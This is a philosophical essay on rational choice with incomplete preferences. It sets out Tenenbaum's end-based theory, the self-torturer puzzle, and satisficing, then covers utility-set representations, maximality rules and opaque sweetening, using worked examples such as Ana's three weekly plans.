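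A decision theorist could reply that completeness restricts only the form of someone's preferences, as transitivity does, and leaves the content alone. Tenenbaum has a formal restriction of his own in the ban on incompatible ends. But he can explain the ban, because anyone who pursues incompatible ends will fail at one of them. To defend completeness in the same way, you would have to show that people with preference gaps will fail at something too, which is the aim of money-pump arguments. Without such an argument, Tenenbaum seems right to treat completeness as an extra demand. (Some decision theorists drop completeness and model agents with incomplete preferences. He thinks that they still start from the wrong attitude.)

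### Where preferences come from

Tenenbaum thinks that people's ends produce their preferences in three ways, and that these preferences usually cover only a small range of options.

You can achieve most ends better or worse. If you are building a house and nothing else is at stake, you will prefer bricks to straw, even if a straw house would be acceptable. This preference is relative to an end, and it may not rank every option, since many houses are not clearly comparable even as houses. Rankings for different ends can also conflict. When Tenenbaum cooks pasta for his cousin, adding truffles makes a nicer meal, so truffle pasta ranks higher relative to feeding his cousin but lower relative to saving money.

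You have a Pareto preference (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) for one option over another if it serves some of your ends better and none of them worse. Suppose you want to go hiking to spend time with people you love, to exercise and to enjoy nature, and you have two hikes to choose from. The hike to a glacier lake is more beautiful, quieter and more strenuous than the other. It serves all three ends better, so you should choose it if the choice doesn't affect your other ends.

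Reflective preferences come from priorities. Tenenbaum is watching his Brazilian football team play an important match when he notices that his child is in distress, and he goes to the child. He does this because he has a further end of giving his child's welfare priority over following his team. He doesn't think it is because his desire for the child's welfare is stronger at that moment.

These preferences together still don't give Ana a ranking of her three plans. Her end-relative rankings disagree, and she has no Pareto preference between any two plans, because each plan beats each of the others on at least one end. If she gives her father's care priority over her fitness, she can rank Y above Z, because only the extra exercise favours Z. But that priority doesn't settle how X compares with Y or Z, because in both comparisons the book favours one plan and her father's care favours the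 other. She could also adopt a priority between the book and her father's care, but she doesn't have to. A priority needn't be precise, either. Tenenbaum puts his children before football and still spends plenty of time on football.

The theory also explains the small improvement argument. Ana has a Pareto preference for X+ over X, because X+ only adds an hour of writing. She has no such preference for X+ over Y, because Y still has nine more hours for her father. So we should expect this pattern from anyone who has several ends and too little time for all of them. Tenenbaum concludes that Ana may choose either plan, and he has a separate account of why such choices can still feel hard.

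### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum's main argument that some agents have nothing to maximise comes from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. Its settings are numbered from 0 to 1,000, according to *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a blog post about Quinn's paper. At 0 she feels nothing, and at 1,000 she is in agony, but she can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she gets $100,000 each time she moves up one setting, and she can never move back down.

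At every setting she seems to have good reason to move up, because she gets $100,000 for a change she can't feel. But if she moves up every time, she ends up with $100 million and permanent agony, and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

No utility function can represent these preferences. Let *u*(*k*) be the utility of stopping at setting *k* with the money she has earned by then. The change in utility from 0 to 1,000 is the sum of the changes at each step:

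*u*(1000) − *u*(0) = [*u*(1) − *u*(0)] + [*u*(2) − *u*(1)] + … + [*u*(1000) − *u*(999)]

If she prefers 0 to 1,000, the left side is negative, so at least one step on the right must be negative too. An agent with a utility function will therefore turn down $100,000 at some point to avoid an increase in pain that she can't feel. Orthodox decision theorists can accept this and say there is a last setting at which she may stop.

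Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defend the orthodox view by arguing that she can detect the differences between the settings. She could try the settings many times in different orders and describe how each one feels. She might call one setting "moderately painful" in 3.7% of her trials and the next one up in 4%, and describe both as "slightly painful" in the rest. This is evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more, so at some point the extra pain she should expect will outweigh the extra money.

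Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how often she would use certain words. They also describe a case in which better evidence wouldn't help. In this case, each cigarette has the same small chance of causing cancer, however many the smoker has already smoked. If the chance is one in 10,000, a single cigarette is a minor risk, but 30,000 make cancer about 95% likely. The smoker faces the same choice every time, so if her preferences are stable and she isn't indifferent, she maximises utility only by always smoking or never smoking. Yet it seems rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

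Tenenbaum and Raffman's central objection concerns choices outside the series. Suppose the last permissible setting is 500. Barry has never worn the device, but he has chronic back pain that hurts exactly as much as setting 500. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will raise his pain to the level of setting 501, a difference he can't feel. It would be strange to call him irrational for taking the money. But if the self-torturer prefers 500 to 501, and Barry has the same preferences, he should refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a good theory must respect Non-Segmentation, the principle that the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but may take the money in any single choice on its own.

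The comparison is exact only if Barry is as rich as she would be. At setting 500 she has $50 million, and another $100,000 may not mean much to her. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the payments could grow at each step to compensate. A defender of utility functions could also accept the verdict on Barry. A thousandth of a lifetime of agony isn't obviously a small harm, and if a thousand unnoticeable changes add up to agony, some of them may well do real damage. The disagreement is partly about whether pain can get worse without anyone noticing, so Non-Segmentation is a strong intuition but probably not decisive.

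*Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* raises a different problem, based on the sorites paradox. One grain of sand never seems to turn a pile into a heap, but it doesn't follow that there are no heaps. If the self-torturer's reasoning is just another instance of this paradox, it gives us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's reply to this objection fails for the self-torturer and doesn't extend to most other vague projects. Tenenbaum's best answer is that repeated gambles, like the smoker's, produce the same puzzle without anyone crossing a vague threshold. This helps, although how much risk is too much for the smoker is also vague.

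### Rational at each moment, irrational overall

Tenenbaum and Raffman treat the self-torturer like anyone with a long project. Ana, for example, is wondering whether to read another newspaper article or get back to writing her book. One more article won't stop her from finishing the book, and neither will the one after that, but if she always reads on, she won't write it. Her overall pattern of choices is then irrational, even though no single decision to keep reading is, because there is no particular moment at which she has to write.

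Ana therefore needs permission to write even when she would rather read, or she could never finish a long project. She also has to use that permission often enough to finish, but a theory that required her to use it at exactly four o'clock would be stricter than her end requires. The self-torturer has the end of living a life relatively free of pain, so she may stop at any of a range of settings, as long as she stops. Barry's single injection doesn't threaten that end, so he can take the money.

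Tenenbaum calls this result nonsupervenience, because whether someone is rational at each moment doesn't settle whether she is rational over the whole period. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, accepts this but doubts his stronger claim that every moment could be free of irrationality. When you turn on the oven to bake a cake, you are already making it, even if the kitchen burns down before you finish. Similarly, someone who watches television instead of writing may already be frittering away her life, and so be irrational at that moment, even though she completes no irrational action in it.

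Tenenbaum replies that frittering away your life is more like killing someone than like crossing the street. You can be crossing a street even if you never reach the other side, but you weren't killing someone if they survived. So if Ana turns off the television next month and finishes the book, she wasn't frittering away her life. This seems right about "frittering away", but Andreou could say instead that Ana was neglecting her book this month, which may be true even if she finishes it next year.

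An older solution to the puzzle is for the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman suggests that if she went past her chosen setting, she could expect to slide all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum asks why she should expect this when she could stop one setting later. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, answers that even a significant risk of sliding into agony is a good reason to stop as planned. That is sound advice for someone who can't trust herself, but it doesn't show that the chosen setting was better than the next one.

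### Why "good enough" can be an ideal

If no setting is the best place to stop, the self-torturer can only choose one that is good enough. This is called satisficing. Its defenders often recommend it as a shortcut for people with limited time and brainpower, but Tenenbaum thinks it is the right standard even for an agent who could calculate anything.

Defences based on human limits have a problem. A woman selling her house may accept $150,000 because it is good enough, although she could probably get more by waiting. But if a buyer wrote down offers of $150,000 and $160,000, she would be irrational to take the lower one. So being good enough can't always justify a choice. If she accepts the first offer to avoid the stress of waiting, she may be maximising over everything she cares about, including her peace of mind.

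Tenenbaum's own defence applies even if waiting and deciding have no drawbacks. The singer now wants to do enough singing and enough training. Another millisecond of singing never spoils her training, so there is no maximum amount of singing that still leaves enough time to train, and even a perfect calculator couldn't find one. She succeeds if she does enough of both, but she still can't choose a worse option for no reason. Neither can the woman with two offers for her house, who has a Pareto preference for the higher one.

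However, the argument shows that satisficing is an ideal only if there is no last moment at which the singer could stop and still train enough. Tenenbaum often adds that if there is such a moment, she can't know when it is. But in that case she satisfices because of her ignorance, and someone who knew the moment could maximise.

*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) denies that people's ends are vague. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, and that it would be strange to write a book aiming for some vague level of sufficiency. Some authors may indeed have no such aim. But even if Ana wants to write the best book she can, she also wants other things, and she can rank every possible draft without knowing how much better the book must get to justify another month away from her father.

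Andreou agrees that the self-torturer can't maximise, but thinks she should aim for more than "good enough". If she finds setting 0 satisfactory and setting 20 great, it would be rash to stay at 0. Andreou proposes that when every option has a better alternative, the agent should choose one that falls squarely within the highest category available. Categories such as "terrible", "bad", "satisfactory", "good" and "great" apply to the whole situation, including both the pain and the money. The lowest settings might be bad or satisfactory, the middle ones good or great, and the highest ones terrible. So there is a highest category even though there is no best setting. If all the options are bad or terrible, she should settle for a bad one.

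Tenenbaum uses such categories too, but only within each end. He has heard that a meal at Geranium, a restaurant in Copenhagen, is superb, and he considers one at his local taqueria pretty good. If he can't afford Geranium as well as a new car and a very comfortable retirement, he can settle for an excellent meal near home. The self-torturer can likewise settle for "a significant amount of money" and "just a little pain". But Tenenbaum doesn't see what would make $2 million and a slight pain "great" as a whole, other than the strength of her desires. He adds that the two proposals may differ in little more than notation.

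Andreou's example is still persuasive. People judge that their lives are going well or badly overall, and someone who would call setting 20 great needs a reason to stay at 0. But her proposal works only for agents who make such judgements, and it gives them much less than a complete ranking. Ana, for example, could find both X and Y good and still have no preference between them.

Andreou and Tenenbaum also disagree about waste. Larry can't decide between being a professional footballer and a stay-at-home father. He decides on football, spends $200 on a ball and net, and changes his mind ten minutes later. Tenenbaum thinks Larry isn't irrational, unless he does this so often that he no longer has enough money. Andreou thinks something has already gone wrong, because Larry could have become a stay-at-home father without losing the $200. She seems right about his choices taken together, since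 he lost the money and none of his ends gained anything, but it doesn't follow that he should have ranked the two careers.

### Acting without certainty

The agents discussed so far have mostly known what they could achieve. Decision theory is especially useful when agents don't know this, because it weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Tenenbaum's theory has no overall utilities to weight, so he needs another account of risk.

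He argues that uncertainty changes what people are doing. During the pandemic he set out to travel from Toronto to Rio de Janeiro, then realised he didn't know whether he could make the round trip on his dates. From then on, he thinks, he could only be *trying* to travel to Rio. Trying has its own ranking, just as building a house does. Other things being equal, someone trying to do something will prefer the way that is more likely to work. But this doesn't settle how someone trying to make money should weigh a small safe gain against a large risky one. She also needs a reflective preference about risk, and the theory allows many different ones.

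Tenenbaum can therefore accept some choices that expected utility theory forbids. In a well-known example from Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million has been replaced with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. Someone who satisfies the independence axiom and prefers the certain million would therefore also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. Tenenbaum points out that a person who takes the certain million *knows* that she will make that money, whereas with every other option she is only trying to make money. He concludes that she can rationally treat the certain million differently.

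Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, doubts that uncertainty changes the action in this way. You can have the end of writing a successful book, not just of trying to write one, without knowing whether you will succeed. Many important ends are uncertain, including the self-torturer's end of a relatively pain-free life, since hardly anyone knows a sure way to avoid chronic pain. Tenenbaum's theory therefore depends heavily on his account of trying, and Paul doubts that there is a clear standard for whether someone has tried, or done her best. Staying out all night at a party may be compatible with trying to run a marathon the next day. A rational runner will still stay at home if the party would stop her from completing the marathon, because she judges her plans by whether she will finish the race, not by whether she will count as having tried.

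Tenenbaum replies that he can't simply extend his main principle to uncertain cases. People shouldn't always take the means most likely to work, because these might ruin their other ends. Requiring only means that might work would be too weak, since someone who wants a house could then meet the requirement by chatting to a rich stranger who might buy her one. Trying also differs from doing when ends conflict. In an example from Bratman, a video-game player wins by hitting either of two targets, but the game shuts down if he is about to hit both. He can rationally try to hit each one, although he knows he can't hit both.

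These are good reasons to treat trying separately, but they don't fully answer Paul. The runner can see that a night's sleep is better for the marathon than a party. If she also wants to see her friends, she has to decide how much of her chance of finishing to give up for them, and she may have no reflective preference that settles it. Tenenbaum admits that his account of risk needs more work. It would need that work to cover Ana's case too, because she doesn't know how any of her plans will turn out.

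Mayr thinks the account is also too permissive. If you are on your way to meet Mary at her office and realise she might not be there, Tenenbaum allows you to drop the plan. Mayr objects that this can't be rational if meeting her is important to you and she is probably in. Tenenbaum agrees that it may be irrational if the meeting serves a further end you still have, such as keeping up a friendship, and that it might also be foolish for other reasons. But he holds that instrumental rationality never forbids you to give up an end you pursue for its own sake. He does think people who give up too easily have a defect. A coward who abandons every quest at the first sign of danger breaks no rule, but there are many ends she can't pursue.

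### Doing it enough times

Tenenbaum wants a theory that guides people as well as evaluating them, but Mayr questions whether Tenenbaum has one. Mayr imagines wanting to read *War and Peace* during a beach holiday. Whenever he wonders whether to read a chapter or go swimming, on any day of the holiday, he may do either. Mayr doesn't object to a theory that leaves several options open. If he has reason to have a coffee but none to choose a cappuccino over a latte macchiato, he should have one of them but may choose either. On the beach, however, the principle doesn't seem to constrain his choice at any particular moment, so he wonders how it can guide him.

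Tenenbaum answers that "Do it enough times" is all the guidance there is. A skydiver can take a moment to collect herself after her guide opens the door of the plane, but if she takes too long, they will have to close the door and turn back. No theory could specify the exact moment she must bend her legs. She can only know that she must jump soon enough. People who find this guidance too loose over a longer period can adopt what he calls an intermediate policy, such as reading ten pages before breakfast.

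That is a reasonable answer about timing, but Mayr also objects that the theory judges agents in hindsight. Suppose Ana wastes the first few months of her project watching football, then adopts a strict schedule and finishes a decent book in time. According to Tenenbaum, she was rational throughout, as far as the book is concerned, because she succeeded through her own efforts and not by luck. If she had never changed her habits, the same months would have been part of an irrational pattern. She couldn't have known during those months whether she would change, so she couldn't have used the theory to tell whether she was going wrong.

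Tenenbaum replies that if Ana expects to go on wasting time, she has to adopt a stricter policy now, because otherwise she isn't taking sufficient means to her end. This helps her if she can predict what she will do, but otherwise she has to decide how much risk to take. Mayr suspects that the theory needs a further principle against relying too heavily on one's future self, and thinks the acceptable risk depends partly on how important the end is. Tenenbaum can offer Ana no measure of importance apart from any priorities she already has among her ends.

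## Keeping preferences but dropping completeness

Many decision theorists accept that Ana may have no preference between plans X and Y, but still build their theory on her preferences. They drop completeness and keep the other axioms, so her preferences can have gaps but can't form a cycle.

The idea of dropping completeness is as old as modern utility theory. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to say which of two alternatives she prefers. They thought a theory without completeness was possible, with utility measured by a list of numbers instead of one, but they didn't develop it. Aumann developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He granted that other axioms also misdescribe real people, but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness,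 Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

### One function or several

The simplest repair keeps a single utility function but requires less of it. If Ana prefers A to B, the function must give A a higher number, and if she is indifferent, it must give them the same number. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, so the numbers alone don't determine her preferences.

Suppose we give each plan one point per hour. X gets 27, Y gets 23 and Z gets 19. X+, which is X plus an hour of writing, gets 28. These numbers fit Ana's preference for X+ over X, but someone who saw only the numbers might wrongly infer that she prefers X to Y. Giving Z, X, X+ and Y the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 would fit just as well. A one-way function can still help her choose, because she never prefers anything to the plan with the highest number, but she can't tell from the hourly points that Y is also acceptable.

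A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. Ana finds A at least as preferable as B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. If, in addition, at least one function gives A a higher number, she strictly prefers A. If some functions give A the higher number and others give it to B, her preferences have a gap and do not rank the two.

Two functions are enough for Ana's plans. The "book score" gives two points for each hour of writing and one for each hour spent on anything else. The "father score" gives two points for each hour with her father and one for each hour spent on anything else.

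| | Writing | Caring for her father | Exercise | Book score | Father score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X+ | 21 | 3 | 4 | 49 | 31 |
| Plan X | 20 | 3 | 4 | 47 | 30 |
| Plan Y | 10 | 12 | 1 | 33 | 35 |
| Plan Z | 5 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 27 |

X+ beats X on both scores, so Ana prefers X+ to X. Z comes last on both, so she prefers every other plan to Z. But X and X+ beat Y on the book score and lose to it on the father score, so she has a gap between Y and each of them. No single utility function can represent this pattern.

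The set also implies that Ana would prefer X to Y if X improved enough. With five more hours of writing, X would match Y's father score and be far ahead on the book score. We can also add any weighted average of the two functions to the set without changing her preferences, because if both functions score A at least as high as B, so does the average. In effect, Ana thinks an hour with her father is worth somewhere between half an hour and two hours of writing, but she hasn't settled on a rate.

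For options without uncertainty, a suitable set of functions exists whenever the preferences are transitive. Each option defines a function that assigns 1 to every option at least as preferable as it, and 0 to the rest. If A is at least as preferable as B, transitivity ensures that A gets a 1 whenever B does. If A is not at least as preferable as B, the function defined from B assigns 1 to B and 0 to A, so not every function gives A at least as high a number as B. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, writes the numbers as a list, so X would get (47, 30) and Y would get (33, 35). The paper also shows that the functions can be continuous if the preferences are not too incomplete.

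When the options are gambles, they are compared by their expected utility under each function. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) credits Aumann, and later Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, with working out the case in which the agent knows the probabilities but her utilities are unsettled. Aumann (1964) published a correction to his original paper because one of its theorems was false as stated, though it is true if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as they do for Ana. Nau's own result also covers agents with unsettled probabilities. Adding completeness to his axioms reduces the set to a single function.

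Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, points out that if we give up the single function, we can no longer compare any two actions by comparing two numbers. He finds a parallel in physics, where a single entropy shows which states are accessible from which in textbook thermodynamics, but the corresponding question about entangled quantum states requires infinitely many entropies.

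### What she may choose

Ana can't follow the rule "pick the best" if the best option must be at least as preferable as every alternative, because her gap between X and Y means that neither qualifies. The usual replacement is maximality, which the economist Amartya Sen defended. Under this rule, Ana may choose any option unless she prefers another available option to it. From X, Y and Z, she may choose X or Y. If X+ is also available, she may choose X+ or Y.

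This makes a gap different from a tie. If Ana were indifferent between X and Y and had transitive preferences, adding X+ would rule out both. With a gap, it rules out only X. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, observes that preferences usually explain why someone rejected some options, but not why she chose a particular one of the rest. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, see this as a chance to decide on other grounds. They discuss Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the French resistance in England and staying in France with his elderly mother. If neither option was at least as good as the other, he could decide based on, for example, what fitted his earlier choices.

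Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule called E-admissibility, which lets Ana choose a plan only if at least one function in her set ranks it first. Suppose plan W gives her 13 hours of writing, 7 with her father and 5 of exercise, for a book score of 38 and a father score of 32. X beats W on the book score and Y beats it on the father score, but neither beats it on both, so maximality permits W. E-admissibility rules W out because it doesn't come first on either score or on any average of the two. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a similar view of decision-making, in which you identify with one admissible way of completing your preferences and choose what is best according to it.

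Whatever rate Ana settled on within her range, she would find X or Y better than W. But she hasn't settled on one, so a compromise may appeal to her. The case against W is stronger if she can toss a coin between X and Y. The toss has an expected book score of 40 and an expected father score of 32.5, both higher than W's, so she prefers it to W, and maximality now rules out W too. This assumes that the scores reflect how she would weigh gambles. If they were only ordinal, we could add a function that ranks W first without changing any of her preferences.

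Richard Bradley proposes another rule, strong maximality, for agents whose preferences aren't transitive. In his example, a teacher knows only a range for each student's ability:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as equal in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. If she has one prize to give, maximality allows her to give it to Ann or Carol. But then Carol could win even though the teacher has ruled out Bob, whom she ranks as Carol's equal. Under strong maximality, the teacher first rules out anyone she ranks below another student. She then rules out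 anyone she ranks equal to a student she has already ruled out, and repeats this until only Ann is left.

This seems right if we accept the teacher's verdicts, since any complete and transitive ranking that preserved them would put Ann first. But the teacher's tie between Bob and Carol is doubtful. Each is better at one subject, which sounds more like a gap in the ranking than a tie. If it is a gap, both rules would let Carol win. The rules also permit the same choices whenever preferences are transitive, so Ana doesn't need strong maximality.

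### Preferences with reasons and preferences in practice

Ana will carry out only one of the plans that these rules permit. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) represents a decision maker with two preference relations. The first ranks one option at least as high as another if she can convince others that this is right, and it may leave some pairs of options unranked. The second ranks one option at least as high as another if others can't convince her that she is wrong to choose it. This relation ranks every pair because she eventually has to decide.

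Their model applies to people who know what they value but not how likely the outcomes are. Suppose a government is considering a flood barrier, and the evidence puts the chance of a serious flood anywhere between 20% and 60%. With the barrier, the outcome is worth 60 whether or not there is a flood. Without it, the outcome is worth 100 if there is no flood and 0 if there is, so its expected utility is between 40 and 80. The first relation ranks two options only if the same one has the higher expected utility at every probability in the range, so it doesn't rank these two. The second compares the lowest expected utilities, which are 60 with the barrier and 40 without it, so it ranks the barrier higher.

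Gilboa and colleagues compare the first relation to criminal law, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the second to civil law, where the court has to rule for one side. They write that "well-defined preferences are the goal, not the data" for a policymaker who is still working out what to do.

The model is harder to apply to Ana because the gap in her preferences comes from her values, not from unknown probabilities. If she compares the lower of each plan's two scores, Y wins by 33 to 30. But we can double every father score without changing her preferences. The lower scores are then 47 for X and 33 for Y, so X wins. The government avoids this problem by measuring every outcome on one scale. Ana could also fix a scale, but then her choice would depend on which scale she fixed.

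Critics of completeness needn't object to the second relation anyway, since they already accept that Ana will choose one plan or the other.

### A committee with vetoes

We can also think of an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee in which every member can veto a change. In *Why Not Subagents*, John and David are sharing a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

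| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John would veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni. So mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are like Ana's X, X+ and Y.

*Why Not Subagents* argues that the members have reason to bargain away their vetoes. Suppose there is an equal chance that they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, or that they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With vetoes, they refuse both offers. If they agree in advance to accept both, David gains 2 points and John loses 1 from the first swap, and the second does the reverse. Each expects to gain half a point, so both should agree. From then on they act as if they had a complete ranking, with pepperoni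 above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

The bargain depends on the odds of each offer. If the first were four times as likely as the second, John would expect to lose 0.4 points and wouldn't sign, though he might agree to accept only some of the anchovy offers. Ana's two functions represent ways of weighing her ends that she hasn't chosen between, not people with their own interests to protect. Still, if a policy for a series of choices does better on both functions, she has reason to adopt it. Doing so may fill some of the gaps in her preferences, but only for choices she can foresee.

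Committees can also use other rules. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, model an agent as a committee of selves with different beliefs about probabilities. If she ranks one option at least as high as another only when all the selves agree, her preferences are transitive but may be incomplete. If one self's agreement is enough, they are complete but may not be transitive.

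The second rule would make Ana indifferent between X and Y, because each is higher on one score, and between Y and X+ for the same reason. But she would still prefer X+ to X, because it is higher on both scores. This is how Raleigh said a defender of completeness could describe her. So the same two functions fit either account of Ana.

### Two boxes and a coin

Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raised a puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, about how people with gaps in their preferences should deal with risk. In an example from Seamus Bradley, you have no preference between a safari and a scuba-diving holiday, and adding $50 of spending money to one of them wouldn't change that. A coin toss decides which holiday goes in which of two boxes, and the left box also contains $50. You don't see how the coin lands.

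| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Safari and $50 | Scuba and $50 |
| Right box | Scuba | Safari |

It seems obvious that you should take the left box, because both boxes give you the same chance of each holiday and the left one gives you $50 more. Hare calls the principle behind this reasoning Prospectism. A set of utility functions gives the same answer, as long as every function assigns some value to the money.

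But suppose you knew that the coin had landed heads. You would be choosing between a safari with $50 and scuba diving without it, and you would have no preference. You would also have no preference if you knew it had landed tails. So you know that you would have no preference if you were fully informed. According to the rival principle, Deferentialism, you may defer to your better-informed self and have no preference now. A review of *The Limits of Kindness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says this principle sounds very well motivated.

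Both principles are attractive. Under prospectism, only your chances of getting each outcome matter. Under deferentialism, you compare the boxes separately for each way the coin could land, and a gap in your preferences between the holidays can mean that the bonus doesn't make you prefer the left box. The conflict wouldn't arise if your preferences were complete. If you were indifferent between the holidays, for example, you would prefer the left box however the coin landed.

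In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue for taking the money. They defend stochastic dominance, which requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it replaces the other's outcomes with ones you prefer, at the same probabilities. For example, a gamble that pays $4 or $2 on a fair coin flip is better than one that pays $3 or $1 on the same flip, even if the second pays more when the coin lands tails.

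Francis and Gustafsson first challenge the appeal to your better-informed self. Suppose you can have a bonus if a fair coin lands heads or the same bonus if it lands tails. You should be indifferent now, but you won't be once you know the result. So you can't simply adopt every attitude you would have with full information. A defender of Deferentialism could reply that a lack of preference is the only attitude you may adopt in this way, but they see no good explanation of why that attitude should be special.

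They also ask what your preferences over outcomes are based on. Suppose you can't compare being a lawyer, which pays better, with being a poet, which is more fulfilling. You choose between two options, and a coin toss decides which one makes you a lawyer and which makes you a poet. One option also adds $1 to your salary in either career. On average, that option pays $1 more and is equally fulfilling, so everything you care about is either balanced or favours it.

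Their most direct argument uses an apple and an orange, which you can't compare, and poison, which is worse than either in every way. The table shows four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

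Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping poison and a fruit between two equally likely states. You can compare the fruit with poison, so it shouldn't matter to you which state gives which. You should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between the first and the last. The first and last gambles both give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. In the other two states, they give an apple and an orange in opposite orders. So you should be indifferent between a coin toss that gives an apple on heads and an orange on tails and one that gives the reverse, even though you can't compare the fruits. If we add a bonus to both results of one of these tosses, you should prefer that toss.

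The argument relies on the sure-thing principle, which says that when two gambles have the same result in some states, you can ignore those states. This principle rules out the preferences in Allais's example, which Tenenbaum thinks can be rational. But you can reject the argument and still take the left box, because that gives you $50 for certain without changing your chance of either holiday. It is harder to fit this verdict into a general theory. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody (2022) argues that no decision theory for people with such gaps in their preferences can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints.

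Lederman illustrates the extent of the problem with a consumer who can't compare her current holdings with either of two trades. One would give her four apples for two oranges, and the other would give her four oranges for two apples. A fair coin toss between the trades gives her an average gain of one apple and one orange. She would take that gain if someone offered it to her directly, so perhaps she should prefer the coin toss to what she has. But the toss will leave her with one of the two trades, and she doesn't prefer either to her current holdings.

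Lederman therefore proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one outcome of the first to at least one outcome of the second. Ana's set of utility functions violates this principle, since she prefers a coin toss between X and Y to W, but prefers neither X nor Y to W. To keep Negative Dominance, Lederman gives up the independence axiom.

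Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. In their example, a new job offers you a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday and a mystery package. The mystery package is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, so on average it offers less money and less holiday. They think you could prefer the first package to the mystery package even if you wouldn't prefer it to either of the packages the mystery one might turn out to be.

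That is plausible if you value money and holidays at a constant rate. Lederman's objection still has some force when you make a choice only once, because you may never get anything close to the average. But it doesn't apply to Hare's boxes, because that case involves no averaging. Lederman's principle is compatible with stochastic dominance, so someone who accepts the principle can also take the left box.

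### Whether preference is the right starting point

Tenenbaum objects that decision theory without completeness still wrongly starts from preferences, since Ana's preferences come from her ends. The line set by the two scores is also sharper than her ends support. X and Y remain unranked with four more hours of writing but not with five, and nothing about the book or her father explains why the line should fall there. Changing the functions would only move the line, unless we let the line itself be vague.

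The self-torturer is a more serious problem, because her preferences form a cycle. A set of utility functions always gives transitive preferences, so no set can represent hers. A decision theorist could say that her preferences really have gaps between some neighbouring settings. But Tenenbaum and Raffman describe someone who would happily take $100,000 for any single step, which looks like a preference.

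Defenders can reply that the theory still predicts choices and guides advice without completeness. It predicts that Ana won't choose Z, or choose X when X+ is available, and that she may go back and forth between X and Y but will stop if X gains enough hours of writing. (Whether someone could exploit the gaps in her preferences through a series of trades is a separate question.) An adviser who knows only roughly how she weighs her ends can rule out any plan that does worse at every rate in her range, and let her choose among the rest.

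The theory can also handle risk, which Tenenbaum's account covers less fully. If one prospect has a higher expected utility under every function in the set, Ana should prefer it, even if she can't compare all the outcomes. Tenenbaum could borrow this method by treating the set as a rough summary of how Ana's ends allow her to weigh her options. But he would have to reject what it implies about Allais's example, because each function in the set satisfies independence.

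## Whether people have a ranking to consult

Decision theorists and Tenenbaum disagree about where a theory of rationality should start, and also about the factual question of whether people have a ranking to consult. When Ana chooses between plans X and Y on Sunday night, she may already have a ranking that careful thought would reveal, or she may have only her ends and have to work out a preference from them, if she forms one at all.

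### Working out what an end involves

Sartre's student came to him for advice, torn between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Sartre used the case to cast doubt on whether reasoning can answer such a question. That doubt is natural if reasoning about a choice means finding out which option ranks higher, since the student could look for a ranking and find none. But he could also think about what his ends involve. In Sartre's telling, he worried that he might reach England and end up filling in forms in an office. He could ask whether that would count as fighting for his country, and whether his mother needed him to be at home or only to survive.

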